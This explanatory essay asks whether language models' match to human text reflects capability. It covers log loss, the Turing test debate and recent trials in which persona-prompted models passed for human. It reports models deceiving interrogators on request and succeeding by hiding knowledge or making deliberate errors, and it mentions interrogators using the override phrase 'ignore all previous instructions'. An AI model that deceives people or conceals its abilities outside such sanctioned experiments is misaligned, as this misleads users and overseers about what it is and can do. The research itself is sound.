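# Does matching human text measure capability or something else?

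## What it means to match human text

A language model is a computer system that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of a passage. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the web, and its probabilities gradually come to resemble those of the writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin this way, and the same systems translate, write software and answer exam questions. Resemblance to people is also a much older standard for judging machines. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950, in which a machine does well if a questioner who exchanges typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person.

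Capability is how well a system does a task, judged by the result, which makes it different from both kinds of resemblance. A pocket calculator, for example, is very capable at arithmetic but doesn't resemble a person. Still, a machine that predicts what a chemist will write next presumably needs some knowledge of chemistry, so resemblance and capability are very likely related. How they relate depends on what "matching human text" means, and the phrase has several meanings that simple arithmetic can distinguish.

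### How a model assigns probabilities

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one, as Calvin University's *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models* explains. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show a model that, after the phrase "So long and thanks for", gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. (Real vocabularies often have 100,000 tokens or more, and each token gets some probability, however small.) Once "all" is added to the phrase, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Multiplying 0.44 by 0.77 gives the probability of the pair "all the", about 0.34. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens in this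 way gives a probability for a passage of any length.

A program can easily use a predictor of this kind to write text. It draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. This is called sampling. The program can also pick the most likely token every time, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones instead.

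Training a language model resembles a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1951, in which a player guesses a text letter by letter and hears the right answer after each miss. When the model's prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to give the token that came next a higher probability. The target is the human text distribution, meaning the probability of each possible continuation of a given passage in text that people wrote. Nobody can look up these probabilities, because almost any twenty-word passage has occurred only once and had one continuation. Training and testing therefore both have to work from single outcomes.

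### Log loss and its two parts

The usual score for a model's predictions is log loss, also known as cross-entropy loss, pretraining loss or log-perplexity. For each token in a test text that was not in the training data, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token, given the tokens before it. The score is the average over all the tokens. For example, if a model assigned probabilities of 0.44 and 0.77 to the last two tokens of "So long and thanks for all the", their losses would be −ln 0.44 = 0.821 and −ln 0.77 = 0.261, which average 0.541. Lower scores are better, and they range from zero, if the model assigned every token a probability of 1, to infinity, if it assigned any token a probability of 0. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for logarithms to base 2 (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

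Perplexity is the exponential of log loss, here e^0.541, or 1.72. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model was choosing among. For example, a model that spreads its probability evenly over three tokens has a perplexity of 3.

Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the score in bits also measures how much storage the text needs. Anyone who has the model can store a token in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to it, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better.

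On human text no model can push log loss all the way to zero, because people do not always write the same thing after the same words. Entropy is the log loss that remains even for a perfect predictor, one whose probabilities equal the true ones. KL divergence (after the mathematicians Kullback and Leibler) is whatever a model incurs on top of that. Hence the identity

log loss = entropy + KL divergence

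If p(x) is the true probability of token x and q(x) is the model's, the expected log loss is the sum over all tokens of −p(x) ln q(x). Since −ln q = −ln p + ln(p/q), this sum splits into the sum of −p(x) ln p(x), which is the entropy, and the sum of p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), which is the KL divergence. Entropy depends only on the text. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same (*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, 2026). The loss is therefore lowest when the model exactly matches the human text distribution, and both overconfidence and underconfidence increase it.

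A measured loss is the sum of the text's entropy and the model's KL divergence from the true probabilities, and the measurement doesn't separate the two. Greene compressed several texts with three models from the open Qwen3 family and counted the bits used per byte of the original. The largest model needed 0.60 bits per byte on news articles from 2026 and 1.87 on James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. Some of that gap must come from Joyce's unpredictability and some from the model's poor fit to Joyce, but the totals don't show how much comes from each. Comparing two models on the same text is safer. The smallest Qwen3 model needed 0.80 on the news articles. The entropy of the articles is the same for both models, so the whole difference of 0.20 is a difference in KL divergence, and the larger model is that much closer to the true probabilities. Scores from different developers are harder to compare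 because different tokenizers and training data give different scores, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Matching human text also always means matching a particular body of text. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) gives the example of two photo collections. A model that had learned the first perfectly would still have a nonzero KL divergence on the second, because the collections differ. "Human text" can likewise refer to different collections. Jurafsky and Martin note that authors from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of the training data. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 come from the company's own codebase.

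### One multiplication, worked through

Suppose many people answer the question "What is 17 × 24?" on paper. Ninety per cent write 408, which is correct. The other ten per cent forget to carry the 2 after multiplying 7 by 4, and write 388. If each answer is a single token, the human text distribution after this question is 0.9 for 408 and 0.1 for 388.

A model that matches human text perfectly gives 408 a probability of 0.9 and 388 a probability of 0.1, the same as their frequencies in the text. Its loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.1054 nats when the text contains 408 and −ln 0.1 = 2.3026 nats when it contains 388. The average loss is 0.3251 nats, all of which is entropy.

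A model that is better at arithmetic and gives 408 a probability of 0.99 has a slightly lower loss on the right answers (0.0101 instead of 0.1054) but a much higher loss on the wrong ones (4.6052 instead of 2.3026). Its overall log loss is 0.4696, so its KL divergence is 0.1445. A model that is certain of 408 has an infinite loss, because it gives a probability of zero to something that one person in ten wrote.

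| Probability of 408 and 388 | Log loss (nats) | KL divergence | Wrong when sampled | Wrong when taking the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (perfect match) | 0.3251 | 0 | 10% | never |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.3618 | 0.0367 | 20% | never |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.4696 | 0.1445 | 1% | never |
| 1 and 0 | infinite | infinite | never | never |

The model at 0.8 has a lower log loss than the model at 0.99, but it makes twenty times as many arithmetic mistakes when sampled. A lower log loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean better arithmetic.

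If a model matches human text perfectly, sampling its answers to 17 times 24 reproduces people's mistakes at the rate people make them. A program that always takes the model's likeliest answer instead is right every time, because most people can multiply 17 by 24. Sampling therefore doesn't give the best answers, but better ones are easy to get from the same model. On a question where 60% of people make the same mistake, however, that mistake is the likeliest answer, so a program that always took it would go from being wrong 60% of the time to being wrong every time.

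### Predicting text and passing for human

So far, matching has meant assigning the right probabilities to human text. In the Turing test, it means producing text that a judge takes for human, where the judge is a person or program that tries to tell a model's output from a person's. A model with perfect probabilities would also match in this second sense, because at zero KL divergence its sampled text would have exactly the same statistics as human text, and no judge could do better than chance. When the probabilities are imperfect, a system can do well in either sense and very badly in the other.

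*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) gives the example of a lookup table for images. The equivalent for text would be a program that stores a million letters written by people and prints one at random. Any judge who had not seen the printed letter before would be convinced that a person wrote it. But the program assigns zero probability to every letter it hasn't stored, so its log loss on new letters is infinite.

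*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) describes the opposite case, a model that outputs noise 99% of the time and high-quality samples the other 1%. A judge reading its output would notice the noise almost at once. But the model gives any real passage at least a hundredth of the probability that a consistently good model would, so its log loss on the whole passage is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, higher. Over 1,000 tokens that is less than 0.005 nats per token, which is easy to miss.

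Both cases are contrived, and for real models the two kinds of match may well go together. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* cites 2013 work in which image models with better probabilities also fooled human observers more often, but warns that the correlation may disappear for models with other training objectives. The correlation still doesn't always hold for image models. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) found that models with better probabilities often scored slightly worse on a standard measure of visual realism.

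In the multiplication example, a program that always prints 408 gets every answer right. But a judge who collected fifty of its answers, supposedly from fifty people, would have reason to be suspicious, because fifty people picked at random would all be right only about once in 200 tries.

### A population or a person

Very different groups of people can produce the figures 0.9 and 0.1. Everyone might make a mistake one time in ten, or nine people in ten might always be right while the tenth is always wrong. A single question can't distinguish these two groups, but a set of ten such multiplications can. About 35% of people in the first group would get all ten right, compared with 90% in the second, where the rest would get every one wrong.

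To match the second crowd, a model has to start at 0.9 and 0.1 and then, once the sheet contains a slip, put all its probability on the slip for every later question. A good predictor of a population has to infer from the context which member is writing, and a longer context narrows the crowd. The heading "Answer key" would also narrow it, and would push the probability of 408 close to 1. A model that ignored the context and drew each answer independently at 0.9 and 0.1 would have the right share of errors overall, but it would produce sheets with a few scattered slips, which nobody in the second crowd writes.

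A model can match a population without resembling any single person in it. To match a particular writer, the model needs that writer's text, either in its training data or in the passage it is given.

### Base models and post-training

This applies most directly to a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Base models make poor assistants. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, an early GPT model was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and continued with "The small dog crossed the road", which is plausible text but doesn't answer the request. Post-training then turns a base model into an assistant or agent. Developers train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked. They also use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns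 a high score, such as when the model solves a mathematics problem correctly. A reward for 408 would push the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 towards 1 and 0, so the errors would vanish while the KL divergence from human text grew without limit.

Capability that comes from post-training does not show up in the base model's log loss. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) estimates how much this matters for reasoning models with public weights. With base-model perplexity held fixed, their scores on an index of many benchmarks still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models (52%, 95% interval 35% to 75%).

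### What a good match might indicate

A close match to human text might indicate capability. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, takes this view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He regards progress in prediction as key to understanding the advance of AI and proposes perplexity as a common measure for the industry. A close match might instead indicate human-likeness, meaning that the system behaves as people do, with the same kinds of errors and style.

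Knowledge of what people write is different from both. A model that correctly assigns 388 a probability of 0.1 contains information about the mistakes people make when carrying, and a program built on that model can use this information without ever making those mistakes.

When the evidence for a match is a judge's verdict rather than a loss figure, it may reflect the judge more than the program. ELIZA, a program from 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by simple text substitution. As Jurafsky and Martin recount, people became so involved with it that some asked its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, to leave the room while they typed.

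## The Turing test, from Turing's argument to the 2025 trial

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began by asking whether machines can think. Answering that requires defining "machine" and "think". If ordinary usage decided the definitions, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which Turing considered absurd. He therefore replaced the question with a closely related one in less ambiguous words.

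His substitute is a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before. The machine is thus compared with a man who was also pretending. Most researchers have since used a simpler set-up, in which a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

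Typing prevents the interrogator from judging the players by their bodies or voices. Turing saw no point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial skin. The interrogator could still ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions included a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge (the respondent declined), an addition problem and a chess problem. He also compared the game to an oral examination, which tests whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". This comparison is probably the best argument for treating the test as a measure of ability, because a respondent relying on memorised material can rarely handle follow-up questions about each answer.

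Turing saw that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. A machine might likewise lose the game because it thinks very differently from us. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. Failing the game would therefore show very little, even though passing it would be good evidence of thinking.

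Turing returns to arithmetic when he discusses the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. An interrogator could supposedly unmask a machine by setting it sums, because it would get them all right. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, choosing them to confuse the interrogator. A machine can therefore do better in the game by hiding an ability. In his sample dialogue, the respondent is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. The respondent fails to carry a 1 into the hundreds column, much like the people who wrote 388 for 17 × 24. Turing doesn't comment on the error, so we can't easily tell whether he planted it.

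Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing gave these figures as a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not as the criterion for passing.

### Block's stored conversations

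The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that even a perfect performance in the game wouldn't prove intelligence. He first removed the judge, because people may reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style or accept a mindless one, as some did with ELIZA. He supposed instead that we could define a sensible reply without asking anybody's opinion. Intelligence would then be the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types.

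His counterexample is a machine that only looks up stored replies. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the interrogator types again, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them. It can continue for an hour without giving a foolish reply, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

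Block's argument doesn't depend on whether anyone could build the machine. He is attacking a definition, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. The objection that nobody could build it rests on the number of possible conversations. Block considers an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

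That reply works against the definition, but it does little to weaken the test as evidence about real machines. LLaMa-3.1-405B, a Meta language model that later did well in the game, has about 405 billion weights. They could not store even a tiny fraction of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so the model must produce its replies by a method that needs far less storage. Block discusses a definition that requires such a method, and answers that anyone who adopts it has already conceded his main point, that intelligence depends partly on what happens inside. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes that point too, arguing that the lack of intelligence in Block's machine follows from its linguistic behaviour and not from its internal processes.

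How the machine works matters less for capability, which depends only on results. A machine that gave sensible replies to every question would be good at conversation even if it worked by lookup. But the stored conversations run out after an hour, so success in the first hour would not show that the machine could continue into a second. Block also suggests a more practical design. People misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only has to do as well as most people might manage with a modest store of replies and some tricks like ELIZA's. An experimenter can test how well such tricks work by entering ELIZA in the game.

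### French's seagulls

The psychologist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, took almost the opposite view. He agreed with Turing that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but he thought only something that had lived a human life could pass. He imagines an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there can't define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as able to fly if they can't distinguish it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds would all fail. Their test is for flying like a local seagull, and French argues that the Turing test is similarly a test for "culturally-oriented human intelligence".

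French argued that an interrogator could expose a machine with what he called subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on unconscious associations. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". An interrogator could time a group of people on many such pairs before the test, give both candidates the same task and judge the one whose times were closer to the group's average to be the human. The interrogator could also ask how well the invented name "Flugly" suits a teddy bear or a glamorous film star. Most English speakers presumably hear "snugly" and "cuddly" in it and prefer the bear. French thought a machine could acquire the right associations only by experiencing the world as people do.

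Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, showed that text can replace some of that experience. He used a search engine covering 350 million web pages to count how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared near "actress", "accountant" and "bear", adding a word of context to each search. The counts were 1 page in 12,216 for the actress, 4 in 21,682 for the accountant and 421 in 508,833 for the bear. These gave ratings of 1, 2 and 10 on a scale of one to ten, the same order French had given. The evidence is weak because the actress's rating depends on a single page and Turney turned the questions into searches by hand. French's side of the exchange, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reports that the method fails on even simple questions because it cannot handle context or the relations between words. Turney agreed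 with French that the test is too strong, because a truly alien intellect would fail it.

Language models handle context far better than Turney's counts did, and they have done well in the game without ever riding a bicycle or smelling cut grass. In the trial by Jones and Bergen described below, questions about human experiences were among the least effective at exposing machines. Such answers may be relatively easy to imitate because the training data contain a lot of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. French's prediction therefore looks wrong for ordinary conversation. The trial didn't attempt his strictest procedure, a much harder test that uses reaction times and a polled comparison group. Some evidence also supports him. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the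 slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

The seagull argument doesn't depend on whether machines can pass the test, because a very capable machine that doesn't write like a person will still fail.

### Imitation as a goal

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that AI researchers should stop treating the test as a goal, because useful machines extend what people can do and an imitation of a person adds little to that. For example, an engineer who wanted a good calculator to pass would have to do extra work to add the deliberate arithmetic mistakes Turing described. Hayes and Ford also criticised the test as an experiment, because a machine passes when judges fail to find a difference, and inattentive judges can produce that result as easily as a good machine can.

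The success of language models, which begin by imitating human writing, complicates Hayes and Ford's case. Imitation can evidently be a productive way to train a machine even if it is a poor final goal. Most developers, however, don't then make their assistants pass for people. In Jones and Bergen's trial, OpenAI's GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA when the researchers only told it to convince the interrogator that it was human. People found GPT-4o useful anyway, which supports Hayes and Ford's view that imitation is a poor final goal.

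In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson made a related argument about wages and power. Machines that match human abilities can replace workers, who then lose bargaining power, while wealth and influence shift to whoever controls the machines. The workers may have no way to reverse this, which is why he calls it a trap. Machines that help people do new things leave them with some bargaining power, and Brynjolfsson thinks such machines also create more value. Automating every task in ancient Greece, he points out, would have given the Greeks plenty of pottery and tunics but no vaccines or aircraft. He accepts that automation has benefits but objects that engineers, executives and governments have too much incentive to pursue it. For example, the United States taxes income from labour more heavily than income from capital.

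Brynjolfsson's argument is mainly about capability, despite the title of his paper. A firm that replaces its bookkeeper with software needs accurate accounts and has no reason to care whether the software seems human. Human-likeness matters more in work that consists of conversation, where customers may want a person or may behave differently when they think they are talking to one. The Turing test is relevant to replacing people in this narrower range of work.

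### Jones and Bergen's trial

For decades the debate had little data because every machine failed the test. That changed in 2025, when the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released the results of a large trial. They published the full account, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026.

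Most earlier trials had two parties, a judge and one partner, and the judge had to say whether the partner was a person. *Who are you?* describes one in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a machine. In Jones and Bergen's own two-party trial, judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time. But a judge in a two-party trial has no real person to compare the machine with, and can call everyone human. In a three-party game, the interrogator must choose between a machine and a person. Interrogators had caught older language models more than 90% of the time in this kind of game.

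Jones and Bergen recruited 284 participants: 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had up to five minutes to question a human and a machine in two side-by-side conversations. The program delayed the machine's replies in proportion to the length of the messages, so that speed wouldn't give it away. Interrogators then chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and explained their choice. In the 1,023 games analysed, the median game lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages, so an interrogator usually had time for only a few questions.

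The witnesses included GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B, each tested with two sets of instructions. The shorter set told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also described the game and gave some recent news. The longer set added the persona of an introverted nineteen-year-old who knows internet culture, uses slang, gives short answers and knows little about the world. GPT-4o received only the shorter set. ELIZA, which needs no instructions, served as a check that interrogators were paying attention. The table shows how often interrogators picked each machine as the human.

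| Machine | Persona | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine passed if interrogators picked it as the human at a rate not significantly below 50%, so it could pass if they guessed at random. Hayes and Ford had identified this weakness, and the trial included ELIZA to address it. Interrogators picked ELIZA in only 23% of games, significantly less than half in both groups, so they could tell some machines from people. Against either model with the persona, they could not reliably identify the human, and they chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real person.

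Turing's forecast was about 25 years early. When the models played without the persona, interrogators were right in 64% of games against GPT-4.5 and 62% against LLaMa. Both models therefore met his threshold of no more than 70%, even though interrogators judged them human in well under half of those games.

### The same model with and without a persona

GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with one set of instructions and 73% with another that added a description of a teenager. Its weights were the same in both cases, so its knowledge of chemistry and skill at writing software were too. A measure of those abilities should not double when a persona is added, especially since this one, if anything, called for the model to show less of what it knew. The trial therefore separates human-likeness from capability quite cleanly. ELIZA's result shows the same separation, because ELIZA did as well as the far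 more capable GPT-4o.

Low scores are therefore poor evidence of inability, as Turing expected. If the researchers had tried only the short instructions, they might have concluded that GPT-4.5 couldn't pass for a person. (The failure was also less clear-cut than the overall figure suggests. On Prolific, the two models without a persona were not significantly below 50%, and it was the students who caught them.)

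One objection is that the people who wrote the persona prompt deserve the credit for the pass. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts on seven models and kept the combinations that worked best. They reply that every program needs some kind of instructions, that people wrote ELIZA's rules too, and that a model with no prompt would fail trivially by admitting to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, which would make the prompt unnecessary. These are good reasons to count the result as a pass, but the models didn't work out how to reach the goal even when the short instructions stated it. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that takes.

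Another objection is that slang and lower-case letters are just tricks. Jones and Bergen answer that a machine in a three-party game always competes with a real person, so to win more than half its games it has to seem more human than most of its opponents. They argue that tricks alone can't achieve this. ELIZA's results support them, since ELIZA relies almost entirely on tricks and loses more than three games in four. Tricks can still decide the outcome when both witnesses converse well. GPT-4.5 conversed fluently with and without the persona, but usually won only with it. A person who writes in careful, complete sentences could easily lose to a machine that uses slang and lower-case letters. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as the model if given the same persona.

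The 73% score is also strange because a system that matched the human witnesses perfectly would win only half its games on average. GPT-4.5 was therefore distinguishable from the human witnesses, and reversing the interrogators' verdicts would have identified it correctly 73% of the time. Turing had assumed that a machine's best strategy was to answer as a person naturally would, and doubted that any other would do much better. In this trial, GPT-4.5's persona beat the average person by a wide margin. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a human, which a machine can fit better than many people do. They add that people also vary in how human they seem, so some would probably beat other people in most games. On this view, GPT-4.5 resembled one unusually convincing person more than the population as a whole.

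### What the interrogators asked about

Turing imagined questions about poetry, sums and chess, but only 12% of the games in the 2025 trial contained a question that tested knowledge or reasoning. In 61% the interrogator made small talk, such as asking about the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. The reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts were most often about writing style (27%), followed by the flow of the conversation (23%), and many could only say that one witness felt right.

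When interrogators did consider knowledge, they often took ignorance as a sign that a witness was human, and verdicts that cited it were among the most accurate. One interrogator judged a witness human because "they didn't know something that any AI should know". To pass, a machine must therefore pretend not to know some things, as Turing had predicted for arithmetic. The test can no longer rank machines by how much they know, because beyond a certain point more knowledge lowers a machine's score unless the machine conceals it.

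Interrogators' beliefs about machines also affected the results. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude or sarcastic, an expectation they had apparently formed from polite modern assistants. The same program might well score differently in ten years if people come to expect something else from machines.

Interrogators were most accurate in games where they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though few tried either. It isn't clear whether these approaches themselves worked or more skilful interrogators happened to choose them. The students were more accurate than the Prolific workers. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but their advantage held for nearly every approach. They may have benefited from shared knowledge of campus life, such as where to eat lunch. Neither familiarity with chatbots nor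 self-reported knowledge of how language models work made a consistent difference.

### Longer games, newer models and other judges

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with games that always ran for fifteen. The 205 new participants, all from Prolific, played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen gave the persona to its successor, GPT-5. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa with the same persona in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models passed again, while ELIZA did worse than before.

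GPT-5's 59% is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 reached with Prolific workers in the shorter games. The newer model was no more convincing, although the experiment can't separate the effect of changing the model from that of the extra time. LLaMa's rate with Prolific workers also fell between the two experiments, from 65% to 56%, but that drop could be due to chance. Longer conversations may help interrogators somewhat, but in the fifteen-minute games they still mistook each of these models for the human more than half the time.

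Segersven and Henttonen ran a trial in Finland in May 2026 and expected the machine to fail, because Finnish is much rarer than English in training data and its spoken form differs considerably from the written one. They also changed the source of the persona by giving ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that the human participants received and asking it to write instructions that would make a model play the part well. They added only a rule that matched the length of the model's answers to the human's. In 36 games, 17 judges identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. A model can now apparently write its own successful persona, which weakens Bergen's remark about the earlier models.

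However, the trial was small, and a machine passes more easily with fewer games when the criterion is that judges' accuracy doesn't differ significantly from chance. The results are also compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time. Segersven and Henttonen didn't include a weak machine like ELIZA to check that their judges could catch one. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the typical judge asked only five questions.

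The Finnish judges also explained each choice as they went along. When they relied on language, they were wrong significantly more often than right. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and one cited a missing comma and the Finnish equivalent of "gonna". They did better when they looked for memories, tastes and feelings, or for known weaknesses of language models. Their near-chance overall result was therefore partly due to a bad rule that many of them shared, and judges who dropped it might identify the same machine.

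People still do fairly well when they can hear voices, which Turing excluded. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that converse in speech and found that human judges classified about 73% of the recordings correctly. Nine AI models that judged the same recordings averaged 45%, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. A dialogue that deceives one judge may therefore be easy for another to classify. Jones and Bergen suggest further trials with experts in AI or psychology, rewards for correct answers, and feedback so that interrogators can practise. Even an expert would fall short of the ideal judge, who knows exactly how probable any text is for both the people and the model. For that judge, log loss determines how much text is enough to tell them apart.

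### Standing in for a person

Jones and Bergen describe the test as fundamentally a measure of substitutability, or whether a system can take a person's place without the other party noticing. Their results are evidence that a system can do this in typed conversations of up to fifteen minutes with strangers. That is enough for some customer service and a good deal of fraud. The results are weak evidence that a system could fool a friend or colleague, who shares a history with the person and would know what to ask. They are no evidence that it could do the rest of the person's job, since few interrogators asked the witnesses to do anything difficult.

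The test also measures deception directly, because a machine can win only if the interrogator comes to believe something false. Jones calls it "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's account, and says that they seem to be really good at it. The researchers in his trial had told the models to convince people that they were human, so the win rates measure how well a model deceives on request. The game was not designed to show whether a model would deceive anyone without such a request, or whether it would have picked up that tendency from human writing or from later training.

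## People and models guessing the next word

The imitation game compares a machine's writing with a person's. Language models are first trained on a different task, predicting existing text, which people can also attempt. The models of 2019 to 2021 are the most useful to compare with people, because they were worse than people at almost everything people use language for. If they still predicted text better, then matching human text closely is a skill most people lack, and a machine can have it without being as capable as a person.

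### Shannon's game

Claude Shannon devised his guessing game to estimate the entropy of English, the loss that even a perfect predictor can't avoid. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon (1951) first tried counting letters. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.70 bits. Knowing how common each letter is reduces this to 4.14 bits, and knowing the previous letter as well reduces it to 3.56. Shannon had no tables for sequences longer than three letters, so he turned to people, who have learned a great deal about what tends to follow what.

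The player sees the text so far and keeps guessing the next character, a letter or a space, until the guess is right. In one passage of 102 characters, the player was right on the first try 79 times and on the second 8 times, and needed more than five tries only 8 times.

To get from guesses to entropy, Shannon replaced each character with the number of guesses it took. The numbers contain the same information as the text, because an identical twin of the player, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could turn them back into letters. The entropy of the text therefore can't be higher than the entropy of the numbers. If qᵢ is the share of characters that took i guesses, this gives an upper bound of −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ. The bound holds however badly the player guesses, but a bad player makes it less informative.

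The guess counts also give a lower bound on entropy, because the same counts can come from more or less predictable text. Suppose a player needs one guess for 80% of characters and two for the other 20%. If every character is a choice between two letters with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.72 bits per character. If instead 60% of characters are certain and the other 40% are equally likely to be either of two letters, the player guesses half of that 40% on the first try. The counts are the same, but the entropy is only 0.4 bits. Shannon proved that the second kind of arrangement always gives the lowest entropy consistent with the counts, which is Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i.

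When the player had 100 letters of context, 80 of 100 first guesses were right, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The proof of the lower bound assumes an ideal player, who always guesses the most likely letter first. Shannon knew that people aren't ideal and used rough calculations to argue that the bound would hold anyway.

The experiment also had only one player, Shannon's wife, according to Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*. Ren and colleagues repeated the game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. With close to 100 characters of context, the players' first guesses were right nearly 80% of the time, much as in 1951. The lowest upper bound the researchers measured directly was 1.41 bits per character, and they estimated the entropy at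 about 1.22 bits per character by extrapolating to unlimited context.

The largest Qwen3 model that Greene tested needed 0.60 bits per byte on news articles. A byte is roughly one character, and the model also had to predict capitals and punctuation, which Shannon's game leaves out. The comparison is rough because the texts and methods differ, but the model apparently needed about half as many bits as the human players. The game therefore probably measured partly the players' shortcomings and not just the unpredictability of English.

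### Sixty people against GPT-3

A fairer comparison would have people predict tokens, as the models do, instead of letters. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues built a website to do this for *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022). The website showed players a random passage from a collection of web pages. Players guessed the single most likely next token, saw the right answer, and then guessed the token after it. The 60 players were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and members of a Facebook group. All were paid $30 an hour.

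The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, got 56% right on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, an open model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, was more accurate than every player.

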